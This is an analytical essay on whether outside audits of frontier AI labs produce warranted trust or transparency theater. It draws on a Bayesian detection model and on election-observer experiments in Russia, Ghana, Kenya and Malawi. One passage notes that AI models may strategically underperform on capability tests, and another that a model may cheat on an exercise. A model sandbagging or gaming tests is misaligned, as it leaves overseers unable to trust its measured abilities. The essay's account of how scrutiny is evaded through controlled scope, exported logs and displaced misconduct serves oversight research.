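# Does outside observation of AI labs build warranted trust or transparency theater?

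## What is outside observation of an AI lab, and when is trust in it warranted?

Outside observation of an AI lab is any arrangement that lets people outside the company see its training, testing or safety decisions, or records of them. The labs discussed here develop frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems performing within a year of the state of the art. Observers include government institutes that test models before release and specialists such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and has conducted several reviews inside AI companies. Most outsiders can examine only the public product and published documents. The few with private access usually get it under a contract whose terms the public rarely sees. Their number should grow, since six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under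 a White House accord signed in September 2026.

Companies cite this scrutiny as a reason to believe their safety claims. It can be a very good reason or almost no reason, depending on what the observers would have found if the company had misbehaved.

### How a company makes a frontier model, and what an outsider could watch

Work starts with pretraining. The company collects an enormous body of text, code and other data, and a neural network learns to predict what comes next in it, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. An outsider could examine the data, the computing power used and the plan for the training run. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), by the auditing organisation Apollo Research, proposes that auditors assess that plan before training begins. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) also proposes that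 outsiders test the model at intervals during training and forecast its abilities from smaller, similar models.

Pretraining produces a "base model" that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Engineers show the model examples of good answers, then have it attempt tasks while human raters, other models or automatic checkers score the attempts. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outsider could read the scoring rules, sample the training examples and compare copies of the model saved before and after post-training. Anderljung and colleagues ask for access to base models and permission to train them further. Both kinds of access would help an observer tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned to refuse requests for it.

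The next stage is evaluation, which outsiders know best. The company tests whether the model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold under attack. Observers can run their own tests, watch the company's, or read the raw transcripts behind a published score. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

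Staff at AI labs often use a model before its public release, and some models are never released. A model can cause harm while only staff are using it, and observers who test only public products would miss that harm. They could learn more about internal use from usage logs, the model's permissions on company systems and internal incident reports.

When the company releases the model, it usually publishes a "system card" that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anyone can then probe the model, and users have often discovered abilities that earlier testing missed. An observer with private access could also check whether the released model is the one the testers saw, which users cannot do. These steps do not follow a strict order, because companies return to post-training after release and constantly change the surrounding software. At every stage somebody decides whether to continue,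 and observers could examine the records of those decisions and interview the people who made them.

### What counts as misconduct

Misconduct here means concealing or misreporting safety-relevant facts, or breaking the law or one's own published safety rules. At an AI lab it takes five main forms:

- The company misreports test results, for instance by leaving out the runs that went badly.
- It tests weakly on purpose, so that a dangerous model looks harmless.
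- It breaks its published safety framework, the document in which it sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.
- It hides incidents, such as a theft of the model or a safeguard that failed.
- It trains the model on test material and presents the resulting score as a measure of real ability.

A software bug that switches off a safeguard for a day is an accident, and it becomes misconduct only if the company hides it or if it resulted from a breached duty. Training on test material often begins innocently too, because data collection sweeps up public web pages that contain benchmark questions. The company is at fault if it knows this and reports the score as though the questions were new. Misbehaviour by the model is a separate category. A developer is not dishonest just because its model cheats on an exercise, but deleting the evidence would be dishonest.

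These categories are easier to define than to tell apart from outside. If a model scores low on a test of hacking ability, it may be unable to hack, or the testers may have been rushed, or they may have given it poor tools because somebody wanted a low score. The model may also have underperformed strategically, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems improve. The score would be the same in every case. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the leading companies underestimate their models' abilities through weak testing and publish too little for outsiders to judge by how much. The post alleges poor testing, and proving intent would take different evidence.

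*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites a catalogue of 43 "questionable research practices" that materially misrepresent what AI systems can do but fall short of explicit research misconduct. An observer who looks only for fabrication will miss all of them.

Anderljung and colleagues argue that AI developers have incentives to conceal evidence of harm, similar to those of the tobacco industry, which did so for about fifty years. Time pressure could also make companies' assurances unreliable, even if no one plans to deceive. Ajeya Cotra, a programme officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, feared that companies would break their safety policies, at least in spirit, because dangerous capabilities would arrive before the precautions were ready (quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*).

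### Trust, trustworthiness and the difference a cause makes

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or institution being trusted, and either can exist without the other. This distinction is central to the philosopher Onora O'Neill's BBC Reith Lectures. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) argued that opinion polls record only how much trust people profess. That is weak evidence of how much they actually trust an institution, since people who say they distrust it go on relying on it, and even weaker evidence of whether it deserves trust. The sensible aim is to place trust well, since more trust is no improvement if it goes to people who don't deserve it.

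O'Neill was sceptical that openness achieves this. Transparency destroys secrecy, but it doesn't prevent deception, which is what damages trust. A company can publish a great deal and still deceive people. Openness may even encourage evasion, because people who know their words will become public have a reason to massage them. Information helps when readers can trace it to a source and check it.

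Almost nobody can check a claim about a frontier model themselves, so people rely on experts who can. But as O'Neill pointed out, relying on an expert already means trusting that expert. An outside observer therefore shifts the question of trust from the lab to the observer, and the public has to ask whether the observer was able to check the claim.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) offers a sharper test. The paper is about users who trust AI models rather than citizens who trust AI companies, but its reasoning also applies to companies. It starts from a "contract", an explicit statement of what the trusted party will do. A party is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if trustworthiness caused it, so that a change in the party's trustworthiness would change the trust. The paper's example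 is a program with an attractive interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and accurate models, but a user who trusts the program because of its interface would trust it just as much if somebody secretly ruined its predictions. That trust is unwarranted even if the program is excellent. An experimenter could measure the warranted part of the trust directly by recording the level of trust, damaging the model, and seeing how far the trust falls.

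For an AI lab, the contract is roughly "we report honestly and follow our own safety rules". Warranted trust rests on evidence that would probably have looked different if the company had misbehaved. This test is hypothetical because nobody can make a company dishonest as an experiment. Photographs of auditors arriving at head office fail the test, since a dishonest company could supply the same photographs.

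### From security theater to transparency theater

The theater metaphor comes from counterterrorism. The security writer Bruce Schneier coined "security theater" in 2003, according to the profile *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007). *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) uses the term for measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. One of its examples is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports with unloaded guns after the September 2001 attacks.

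Measures that make people feel safer without protecting them can survive when the danger is rare, because there are too few incidents to test them, as Schneier (2008) explained in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*. Burglaries are common, so people soon learn from crime figures if an alarm is useless. But if a country suffers no terrorist attack before or after it buys a defence system, nobody can tell whether the system works. Observation of AI labs has the same weakness, since years without a public catastrophe would be consistent with either good or useless oversight.

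A second line of thought comes from accounting. According to the London School of Economics, its professor Michael Power was the first to identify what he called the "audit explosion", the spread of auditing from company accounts into governance at large. His book on the subject is subtitled *Rituals of Verification*. In his account, audit becomes ritual when auditors check that an organisation has the proper procedures and paperwork, and the public is reassured because an audit happened. O'Neill, who borrowed the phrase "audit explosion", described schools choosing easier examination boards to improve their published results. Power wrote in The Independent that strict outside checks were needed against fraud and waste, and that Britain's mistake was to let a narrow form of these checks displace other kinds of accountability.

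Researchers have since applied the complaint to software. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of programs that interpret DNA evidence, uses the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. It also discusses New York City's law on AI hiring tools, under which an audit can meet the legal requirements without fully assessing bias.

Transparency theater is visible openness that raises confidence in a company without making undetected misconduct less likely. Even an honest company that invites sincere and competent observers can produce it, if the same access would not have exposed misconduct at a dishonest company.

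### How much a clean report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts a number on this. Let p be the probability, before any observation, that a company is honest. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that observers would see misconduct, recognise it and make it public if it were there. Assume for now that honest companies always get clean reports. Then

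P(honest | clean) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Suppose eighty of a hundred companies are honest (p = 0.8) and observers have a 5% chance of catching each dishonest one (d = 0.05). On average, they catch one of the twenty. That leaves ninety-nine companies with clean reports, eighty of them honest, so a reader's confidence that any one of them is honest rises only from 0.80 to 0.81. With d = 0.9, observers catch eighteen, leaving two dishonest companies with clean reports, and confidence rises to 0.98, even though the reports may be worded identically in both cases.

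| Detection probability d | Belief after a clean report, starting from 0.8 | Starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Detection requires someone to see the evidence, recognise it for what it is, and get it published, so d is the product of three probabilities. If these are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, each given that the previous step succeeded, d is only 0.15, and a clean report raises belief from 0.80 to about 0.82. An arrangement can therefore have reasonable odds at each step and still provide almost no evidence. d also can't exceed the lowest of the three probabilities. With a 0.5 chance of publication, even perfect access and expertise leave d at 0.5.

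The three factors correspond to requirements for outside scrutiny that Anderljung and colleagues describe. What observers can see depends on their access and on who sets the scope, since a developer that controls the scope can mark important questions as off-limits. Recognizing a problem takes expertise and a willingness to search. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions standards only during regulators' tests, so a tester who followed the standard procedure saw nothing wrong. Publication depends on who controls the findings. Enron's auditors, whom Anderljung and colleagues cite as a warning, neither uncovered nor reported the company's fraud.

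Each kind of misconduct has its own d. A team that tests a finished model for two weeks may have a fair chance of catching an inflated score but no chance of catching a hidden security breach, so its clean report should raise confidence only in the score. Extra reports help only if they could fail independently. Two observers who each have a d of 0.15 and look in different places raise belief from 0.80 to about 0.85, but a second observer who reads the same company-selected documents as the first adds little. O'Neill made this point by noting that reading extra copies of the same newspaper doesn't make a story more credible.

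The assumption about honest companies is generous. If observers also raise false alarms, a clean report is weaker evidence than the table suggests, and if they criticise honest and dishonest companies equally often, it is no evidence at all. The formula also leaves out deterrence. A company that expects exposure may behave better, which raises p before any report appears. Or it may move its misconduct to a place, time or stage that observers do not cover. This displacement lowers d.

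For Jacovi and colleagues, the ideal evaluation (d = 1) is one that a party can pass only if it is capable of keeping its contract. Current practice falls far short of this. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only the highest can rule out deception by the company, as opposed to honest error. They place the best current work at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

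### Why compare AI labs with elections

No one has measured d for an AI lab. The nearest field where researchers have measured something like it is elections. They sent observers or cameras to some polling stations but not others and compared the results. The two situations have much in common. A powerful insider runs the process, often a government that wants to stay in office. Outsiders, especially the losing side, have to live with the outcome but cannot watch every ballot. Honest and dishonest governments both benefit from a clean verdict by observers.

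The comparison fails in some important ways. An election has a fixed day that observers can prepare for, while a lab trains, tests and modifies models all year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Observers of AI labs also lack an agreed rulebook. Election observers can measure a government's conduct against election law, which binds it at least formally, but AI companies write most of their own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces this practice to September 2023, when several companies began voluntarily publishing protocols for testing and containing severe risks. Companies can also rewrite these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse a retreat from its commitments to pause development, and OpenAI to end its leadership's power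 to override the company's internal safety group. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), summed up the index as showing that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. If a company loosens a rule before it would have broken it, even excellent observers will find no breach, and they could truthfully report no violations at a company that had become more dangerous.

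Confidentiality is the remaining obstacle. Apart from the secret ballot, little about an election needs to be kept secret, but rivals and foreign governments would like to steal a lab's models, and some details of its tests, such as those on biological weapons, could help an attacker. Observers therefore work under confidentiality agreements, and a company may hold a redaction right, the contractual power to remove non-public information from their report. Readers can't tell whether a redaction covers a training method or an embarrassing result.

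## How much fraud do election observers detect and deter?

Election observers are outsiders who watch voter registration, voting and ballot counting. They usually reach only a small part of a country. In Ghana's 2012 general election, the main domestic observer group covered 4,500 of 26,000 polling stations (Golden, Ofosu and Sonnet, 2021, *Biometric Identification Machine Failure and Electoral Fraud*). This partial coverage helps researchers, who can use the other stations to get some idea of what happens when no outsider is present.

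### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing results at observed and unobserved polling stations can misstate how much fraud observers deter, because observers don't choose stations at random. Ichino and Schündeln (2012), in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, point out that they tend to go to places that are easy to reach, close to their last stop or likely to have problems. Suppose they visit the worst stations and their presence cuts fraudulent votes from 100 to 60 at each. If the other stations have 40 each, the comparison makes it look as if observers cause fraud. If they instead visit convenient stations that would have been clean anyway, it makes it look as if they deterred fraud when they didn't.

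Random assignment solves this problem. When a lottery decides which polling stations get observers, the stations with and without them will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody has measured. A difference in results too large to be chance must then come from the observers.

Susan Hyde's *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (2007) used a natural experiment from Armenia's 2003 presidential election. International observers received lists of polling stations that had little to do with the stations' politics, which made the assignment close to random. Hyde found that the incumbent's vote share was lower at the stations observers visited than at those they didn't. Her conclusion depends on the assumption that the lists were effectively random. Later researchers avoided that doubt by choosing the stations at random themselves.

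### Moscow, 2011

Before Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, a volunteer group called Citizen Observer trained more than 500 people to watch polling stations in Moscow. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Accountability in Russia* (2012), the researchers (Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues) chose the stations by sorting those in each electoral district by official number and picking every twenty-fifth. That gave 185 stations, and the volunteers could cover 156 of them, or 4.9% of the city's 3,164 ordinary stations. Because picking at a regular interval is not fully random, the researchers checked the 2007 results and found that stations picked in the same way had not differed from the rest. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013), the organisers kept the list secret from both officials and observers until the last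 possible moment.

The vote share of the ruling party, United Russia, was 10.8 percentage points lower at the observed stations. Turnout was 6.5 points lower, as one would expect if officials or party workers had been adding ballots elsewhere. The official count gave the party about 46.5% of the city's vote. The researchers estimated that its real share was at most 35.6% and that fraud had added at least 635,000 votes.

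These are minimum figures because the calculation assumes there was no fraud at the observed stations, when there was some. The researchers therefore made a second estimate of 21 percentage points, or 1.09 million votes, using only the 75 stations where observers reported no serious violations. They call it more realistic but less rigorous. The sampling procedure chose the 156 stations but not this subset of 75, which may have been in neighbourhoods where United Russia already had less support.

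Moscow may also have been unusual. Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016), in *Election observer effects*, studied the same election with 768 randomly assigned observers in 21 Russian cities, and found only small effects on turnout and the ruling party's vote. There may have been little fraud to deter, officials may have cheated in front of the observers, or somebody may have changed the numbers after the observers left. The last of these has happened in Russia. FREE Policy Briefs reports that in the presidential election of March 2012, signed result sheets from 269 stations in St Petersburg gave Vladimir Putin 50% of the vote, while the official figure was 65%. Observing an honest count at one of those stations would not have prevented the figures from being changed later.

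### Where deterred fraud goes

Even when a perfect lottery assigns observers to polling stations, comparing observed and unobserved stations can mislead, because an observer at one station can affect fraud at another. Parties organise fraud across whole districts, and an agent who finds an observer at one station can often drive to the next. The unobserved stations then contain fraud displaced from observed ones, so they no longer show what would have happened without observers.

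If some fraud moves to stations without observers, the total falls by less than the observers deter where they are present. Suppose a constituency has 100 polling stations with 100 fraudulent votes at each, 10,000 in all. Observers go to 20 stations and deter 60 fraudulent votes at each, or 1,200 in total. If half of these reappear, spread evenly over the other 80 stations, each of those stations gains 7.5 fraudulent votes. The observers have then removed 600 fraudulent votes from the election, half the number they appear to have removed at the stations they visited.

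| Share of deterred fraud that reappears | Fraud per observed station | Fraud per unobserved station | Apparent effect (the gap) | Total fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 100 | 60 | 8,800 |
| Half | 40 | 107.5 | 67.5 | 9,400 |
| All | 40 | 115 | 75 | 10,000 |

In this example, the gap between observed and unobserved stations is largest when the observers achieve nothing overall. A researcher who looked only at the gap would rank the three cases in reverse order.

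The Moscow experiment could not rule out displacement. If party workers had moved all the deterred fraud from the 156 observed stations to the 3,008 others, each of those would have gained only about half a percentage point. That would barely change the estimate of total fraud in the city, but it would mean the observers had not reduced it. The list of observed stations was secret, which made such a move hard to plan and is a reason to doubt that it happened on that scale.

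To measure displacement, researchers need places that observers could not have affected. In a two-level design, they randomly choose first which constituencies will have observers and then which places within them the observers will visit. They can then compare unobserved places near observers with places in constituencies that had no observers.

### Voter registration in Ghana, 2008

Ichino and Schündeln used this design to study voter registration before Ghana's 2008 election. A party that plans to have supporters vote twice needs extra names on the register, or turnout will look suspiciously high. The Electoral Commission expected about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly two million. Some of the surplus was innocent, because people who had lost their voter cards registered again instead of asking for a replacement.

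The experiment covered 868 electoral areas, which are subdivisions of constituencies. The researchers put constituencies with similar past results in groups of three and randomly picked one from each group to receive observers, which gave 13 constituencies with observers and 26 without. Within the 13, they assigned observers to 77 areas, a little over a quarter of the areas there. The observers arrived unannounced and stayed for an hour or two on the first visit, then up to a full day on later ones. The researchers measured how much the official register grew between 2004 and 2008, which averaged 25.7% per area.

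Ichino and Schündeln found that voter registration grew by 3.5 percentage points less in areas with an observer than in other areas of the same constituency. But each observer within five kilometres raised an area's growth by 2.7 points, which suggests that parties were taking people to register nearby instead. Observers also had a wider deterrent effect, with growth 4.1 points lower throughout constituencies that had them, perhaps because word spread that outsiders were watching.

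These effects have to be added together. An observed area with no other observers nearby grew by 7.6 points less than an area in a constituency without observers. An unobserved area with one observer nearby grew by only 1.4 points less, because displacement cancelled most of the wider deterrence. For an unobserved area with two observers nearby, the same calculation gives growth 1.3 points *higher* than in a constituency without observers.

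Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies after accounting for all displacement, so Zimmerman and Young overstate the result when they write in *Spillover Effects of Observers in Ghana* that displacement "negated" the reduction. If similar coverage had the same effect nationwide, it would prevent about 87,000 registrations, and fewer than 50,000 votes decided that year's presidential run-off. Ichino and Schündeln warn, however, that their constituencies were not a representative sample and that effects could change at a larger scale.

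The net benefit also depends heavily on the constituency-wide effect, which has the weakest evidence of the three estimates. Its p-value is 0.086, so if the true effect were zero, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time. Without the constituency-wide effect, the other two estimates would imply that observers displaced more registrations than they deterred.

A simple comparison of observed and unobserved areas would have missed this. When Ichino and Schündeln left nearby observers out of the analysis, the difference shrank to 1.6 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Ignoring displacement made observers look too effective in the worked example, but here it hid their effect. This is probably because Ghana's observers came and went during a 13-day registration period, so an observed area could receive people turned away from another observed area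 once its own observer had left.

### Party strongholds and the 2012 experiment

Four years later another team studied fraud in Ghana, this time on election day itself. In *Election Observers and Electoral Fraud*, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2013) set out to measure both fraud at observed stations and how much of it moved to unobserved ones nearby. In 60 constituencies, they placed observers at 1,292 polling stations and collected data from about 1,000 more without observers. They also randomly varied the share of stations observed, to test whether fraud rose at unobserved stations as that share grew.

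The team used signs of fraud that did not depend on an observer's judgement. One was "overvoting", where a station recorded more votes than it had registered voters. Another was ballot stuffing, where the box held more ballots than people who had voted. The overvoting measure understates fraud, since a party can add many false votes at a station with low turnout before the total exceeds the number of registered voters.

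*Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, Hanson's summary for the research network EGAP, reports that observed stations were about 60% less likely to show fraud on a combined measure. Published accounts agree that observers reduced fraud at the stations they watched, but give quite different impressions of how much fraud moved elsewhere. Hanson calls the displacement modest, with a 13% increase in overvoting at unobserved stations in areas with many observers, and concludes that observers reduced fraud overall. The abstract of the journal article, *Electoral fraud or violence* (2019), gives no overall figure. It states that parties moved fraud to unobserved stations in areas dominated by one party, while in competitive areas they instead moved violence, which takes less local organisation.

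Most of the disagreement comes from averaging. Hanson also reports that displacement was "very large" in party strongholds, while in competitive constituencies fraud fell even at stations without observers. If fraud at unobserved stations rose by 40% in half the constituencies and fell by 14% in the other half, the average would be a 13% rise, assuming equal starting levels. (The 40 and the 14 are invented; neither summary gives the real figures.) The 13% is therefore a poor guide to either kind of constituency. The accounts also differ in what they measure. The 2013 conference paper used three indicators of fraud, Hanson's displacement figure covers only overvoting, and the journal article added violence.

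Fraud is probably easier to displace in strongholds because the dominant party can quickly find out where the observers are and has people it can rely on at other stations. Hanson attributes a similar explanation to the researchers. In a competitive area, the rival party is also watching, and agents may not know whom they can trust.

The 2012 experiment mostly doesn't show whether more observers would stop the displacement, because even the most heavily observed constituencies had none of the experiment's observers at about three in four polling stations. In Hanson's account, observers covered 30%, 50% or 80% of the stations in a constituency, and the highest level would have left parties few places to go. But Ofosu (2019) explains in *Do Fairer Elections Increase the Responsiveness of Politicians?* that these were percentages of a sample containing only 30% of each constituency's stations.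 The true coverage was therefore about 9%, 15% or 24%.

Much denser observer coverage may have reduced fraud in Moscow. Tens of thousands of observers turned out across Russia for the March 2012 presidential election, three months after the fraudulent parliamentary vote. FREE Policy Briefs reports that independent counts in the capital nearly matched the official result. The suspicious link between high turnout and votes for the ruling party, clearly visible in December, had disappeared. However, the observers were not assigned at random, and there had been huge street protests since December, so the authorities may have decided that obvious fraud in Moscow was no longer worth the risk. According to the brief, they probably turned to less visible kinds of manipulation, and the St Petersburg figures show that vote totals were still being changed elsewhere.

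### Machines that broke down when no observer was there

In the same 2012 election, Ghana introduced machines that checked voters' fingerprints at every polling station to stop people voting twice. Golden and colleagues found that the machines broke down at some point in about a third of the unobserved stations but only 17% of the observed ones. Observers were placed at random, so differences between neighbourhoods are unlikely to explain the gap.

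They infer that some of the failures were deliberate. A party representative inside the station could take the spare batteries or leave the machine in direct sun until it overheated. Breakdowns were more common in competitive constituencies, where extra votes were more likely to change the result, which fits this inference. Stations with broken machines also had more ballot stuffing, especially if no observer was present.

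Part of the gap may be due to neglect rather than sabotage. The machines were new, their temporary operators had little training, and the batteries needed changing every five hours. Officials may have been more likely to remember to change them with an observer in the room. Observers would reduce failures whether the cause was sabotage or neglect, so the experiment can't separate the two. The link with competitive seats suggests sabotage, but it is only a correlation.

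Another weakness is that the researchers gathered data differently at observed and unobserved stations. Observers recorded breakdowns as they happened, while at unobserved stations researchers had to ask party representatives after the polls closed. Golden and colleagues argue that this should have made the observed stations look worse, since trained observers there reported more problems of other kinds. They got similar results when they used only stations where at least two people had given the same account.

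The finding matters for AI labs because their outside observers often depend on the company's logs and monitoring tools. One gap in a log proves little, but if gaps were twice as common in periods observers did not check, they would be much harder to attribute to chance.

### Deterrence is not detection

Most of these experiments measured how much less fraud took place where observers were present, not d, the chance that observers expose misconduct. An observer can deter fraud without noticing any if the people planning it fear being caught. Petrova gave roughly this explanation for Moscow, telling Princeton University that those involved were perhaps "a little bit afraid".

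The estimates in the 2008 Ghana study came entirely from the official register, because the observers had no checklists for unobserved areas to compare with their own. The formal process for catching false registrations found very little. Citizens and parties could challenge names on the provisional register, but they challenged only about 8,000, or 0.4% of new registrations. New registrations exceeded the expected number by 1.2 million. Some of these people had made honest mistakes, but the gap is still very large.

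The evidence from Moscow comes closest to testing how much fraud observers detect. Observers reported serious violations at 43 of the 156 polling stations. At another 38, they could not get the official record of the count because officials had removed the observers or illegally refused to give them a signed copy. Observers reported no serious violations at the remaining 75.

The vote totals suggest that these reports were fairly accurate. At unobserved stations, United Russia's share clustered around two values, about 25% and about 55%. The researchers interpret the lower cluster as stations without large-scale fraud and the higher one as stations with it. At the 75 stations with clean reports, only the lower cluster appeared. If observers had often missed large-scale fraud, some of these stations should have been in the higher cluster. This doesn't give a value for d, since nobody knows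 how many of the 156 stations had fraud, but it is evidence that a clean report from an observer who saw the whole count was informative.

What observers saw at one polling station was good evidence about that station but much weaker evidence about the others. Observers reduced fraud at the stations they watched, so treating those stations as typical would make the whole city look cleaner than it was. If a company behaves better than usual during an outside review, an accurate report can likewise mislead people about the rest of the year.

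Deterrence can outlast the observers' visit if people expect them to return. Ofosu followed legislators from the 60 constituencies in the 2012 experiment through their next four years in office. Those from heavily observed constituencies spent 19 percentage points more of the public funds they controlled for local projects and constituents' needs. Ofosu thinks they spent more because they expected another closely watched election and could not count on rigging it. To test this, Ofosu wrote to 30 of the 60 legislators, telling them to expect intensive observation at the next election. Those 30 spent about five points more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

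Uncertainty about where observers would be was important in deterring fraud in both countries. Ghana's observer group did not announce in advance which polling stations it would visit in 2012, so officials everywhere had some reason to follow the rules. An AI company usually knows which models and documents its observers will examine, and when, because it has agreed to the list. It therefore has less reason to fear being caught elsewhere, and far more time than a Ghanaian party agent to move whatever it wants to hide.

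## What do election observers miss, and what catches it?

The experiments in Russia and Ghana mostly tested whether observers could deter fraud at the places they visited. But a government can also cheat months before the vote, when officials compile the voter register, or hours after it, when they send the results to the capital and add them up. Polling stations can look orderly in both cases. Courts in Kenya and Malawi have annulled presidential elections that international observers had praised, and the decisive evidence came from records and from officials' failure to check or produce them.

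### Before and after the visit

An observer at a polling station can watch staff look up a voter's name but cannot tell whether the register is accurate. Kenya's register for the August 2017 election had 19.6 million names, and the EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2017) estimated that about one million belonged to dead people. The electoral commission couldn't remove most of them without risking the rights of living voters, because the state's records of deaths were incomplete. These names do harm only if someone votes under them, which Kenya tried to prevent by checking fingerprints. But in nearly half the stations that EU observers visited, the machine failed to recognise at least one voter. The mission's *Interim Statement* (2017) reports that in 43% of those cases staff skipped the proper backup procedure and left no proper record of who had voted.

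Pressure on voters also happens mostly out of sight, and observers on election day can't tell whether a village chief has told someone how to vote. Before Malawi's 2019 election, EU observers attended 124 rallies and other campaign events and saw traditional chiefs take sides at 47 of them, although chiefs had signed a code of conduct requiring neutrality. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2019) adds that the government paid 42,000 chiefs about €1.1 million in fees and arrears shortly before the vote.

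Most visiting observers stop watching once the count ends and the results leave the polling station. A good rating for the voting is poor evidence about the later stages. In Malawi's 2025 election, the EU Election Observation Mission rated voting positively at 99% of the 359 stations it visited, but found the counting less well organised and less transparent.

### Kenya, 2017

Kenya's main protection against changes to the vote totals after the count was a paper form, Form 34A. The presiding officer at each of 40,883 polling stations wrote the totals on it, and party agents were supposed to sign it. The officer then typed the totals into an electronic device, scanned the form and sent both to the constituency and national tallying centres. Constituency officials added up their Forms 34A on a Form 34B, and the electoral commission's chairman added up the Forms 34B to get the national result.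 Anyone with all the scans could check the addition.

Kenyans voted on 8 August. The observer missions published their first findings two days later, while officials were still tallying. The Carter Center (2017), a non-profit founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, rated polling "very good" or "reasonable" at 406 of 422 stations. It warned that electronic transmission had proved unreliable and said it could not yet give an overall assessment. The EU mission, which had visited 631 stations, reported "no signs of centralised or localised manipulation" of the voting and said its final view would depend on the tallying. Together the two missions had visited at most 2.6% of the country's polling stations.

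Their leaders sounded more confident in public. John Kerry, the former US secretary of state who co-led the Carter Center's mission, told reporters that the paper process, not the electronic transmission, told "the story of the election", and asked Kenyans to "believe in the process" (Africanews, 2017). Gant News reported that he was confident in the election's "integrity".

On 11 August the commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 8.2 million votes to 6.8 million. The Supreme Court of Kenya's judgment in *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* records that the commission admitted it had not received results from 11,883 polling stations when it made the declaration. Four days later it still lacked authentic Forms 34A covering up to 3.5 million votes, more than twice Kenyatta's lead.

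Odinga went to court, and the judges ordered the commission to give both sides access to its servers and login records, which would have shown whether anyone had tampered with the data. The commission instead supplied a hard disk of logs it had already downloaded, and refused to disclose their source. The court's computer experts thought the commission should have let all parties read the logs on the servers, or at least downloaded them in front of Odinga's agents. Auditors who receive an export of an AI company's test logs face the same problem, because they can't see what the export leaves out.

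The judges treated the refusal as evidence. Only the commission held the records, so they required it to show that it had followed the law. When it would not, they accepted Odinga's claim that either intruders or officials had interfered with the data, or the commission had bungled the transmission and could not verify the results.

Inspection of the paper forms found more problems. The commission produced 41,451 Forms 34A, several hundred more than there were polling stations, and some looked like duplicates. Of 291 Forms 34B, five lacked the responsible officer's signature and 56 had no watermark, although a director of the commission had sworn that all the forms had security features. The national form was a certified copy, and nobody explained where the original was.

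On 1 September the court annulled the election by four votes to two. The majority found no evidence of wrongdoing in the voting or the counts at polling stations. They objected that the chairman had declared a result without checking it against the Forms 34A, and that the commission had then prevented others from checking it. The commission's side had relied heavily on the observers' reports. The court replied that hardly any observers had looked beyond counting and tallying at polling stations, so their reports could not show whether the later stages were sound.

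Kenyatta may well have won the most votes. Dissenting in *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* (2017), Justice Ndungu pointed out that nobody had challenged the polling-station results, only how they were transmitted. The EU mission examined a random sample of 1,558 Forms 34A and found altered figures in 3% and signs of arithmetical anomalies in 2.3%, with no obvious advantage to either side. But on 19 August, the day after the deadline for challenging the result, 7% of the sampled forms were still not online, and 23% of those online were not fully readable. Until then, the public could not have told an honest count from a dishonest one. In effect, the court ruled that trust in the result was unwarranted whether or not the result was correct.

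More observers at the tallying centres might not have helped much. The Carter Center had sent teams to 37 of the 290 constituency centres and judged that officials ran most of them transparently. In October, it reviewed the court's findings on the forms from those 37 centres (Carter Center, 2017). None of the forms had a signature in the section confirming receipt of the polling-station sheets, and 16% had no watermark.

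### Malawi, 2019

In Malawi's election of 21 May 2019, the problem was in the result sheets. Two days later, the EU mission headlined its first statement "Well-managed, inclusive, transparent and competitive elections", though it also criticised an uneven campaign and warned that the results process was unfinished. The African Union commended the electoral commission for its "professional and ethical" management.

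The EU mission had come close to the evidence that later decided the case. Its observers saw officials struggle to fill in result sheets after counting in poor light, and the constituency tally centres reported difficulties with badly completed sheets. The mission reasonably treated this as an administrative problem, since messy forms are usually just clerical errors, and its observers had no good way to recognise it as a warning sign.

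JURIST's *Malawi constitutional court annuls 2019 presidential election results* (2020) reports that the electoral commission declared President Peter Mutharika the winner with 38.57% of the vote to Lazarus Chakwera's 35.41%, a lead of about 159,000 votes. Chakwera and the third-placed candidate, Saulos Chilima, challenged the result. Daily Maverick's *Malawi ConCourt ruling* reports that their lawyers argued somebody had used Tipp-Ex correction fluid on tally sheets after party agents had signed them. A party agent who watched an honest count and signed an accurate sheet would have had no way of noticing a later change.

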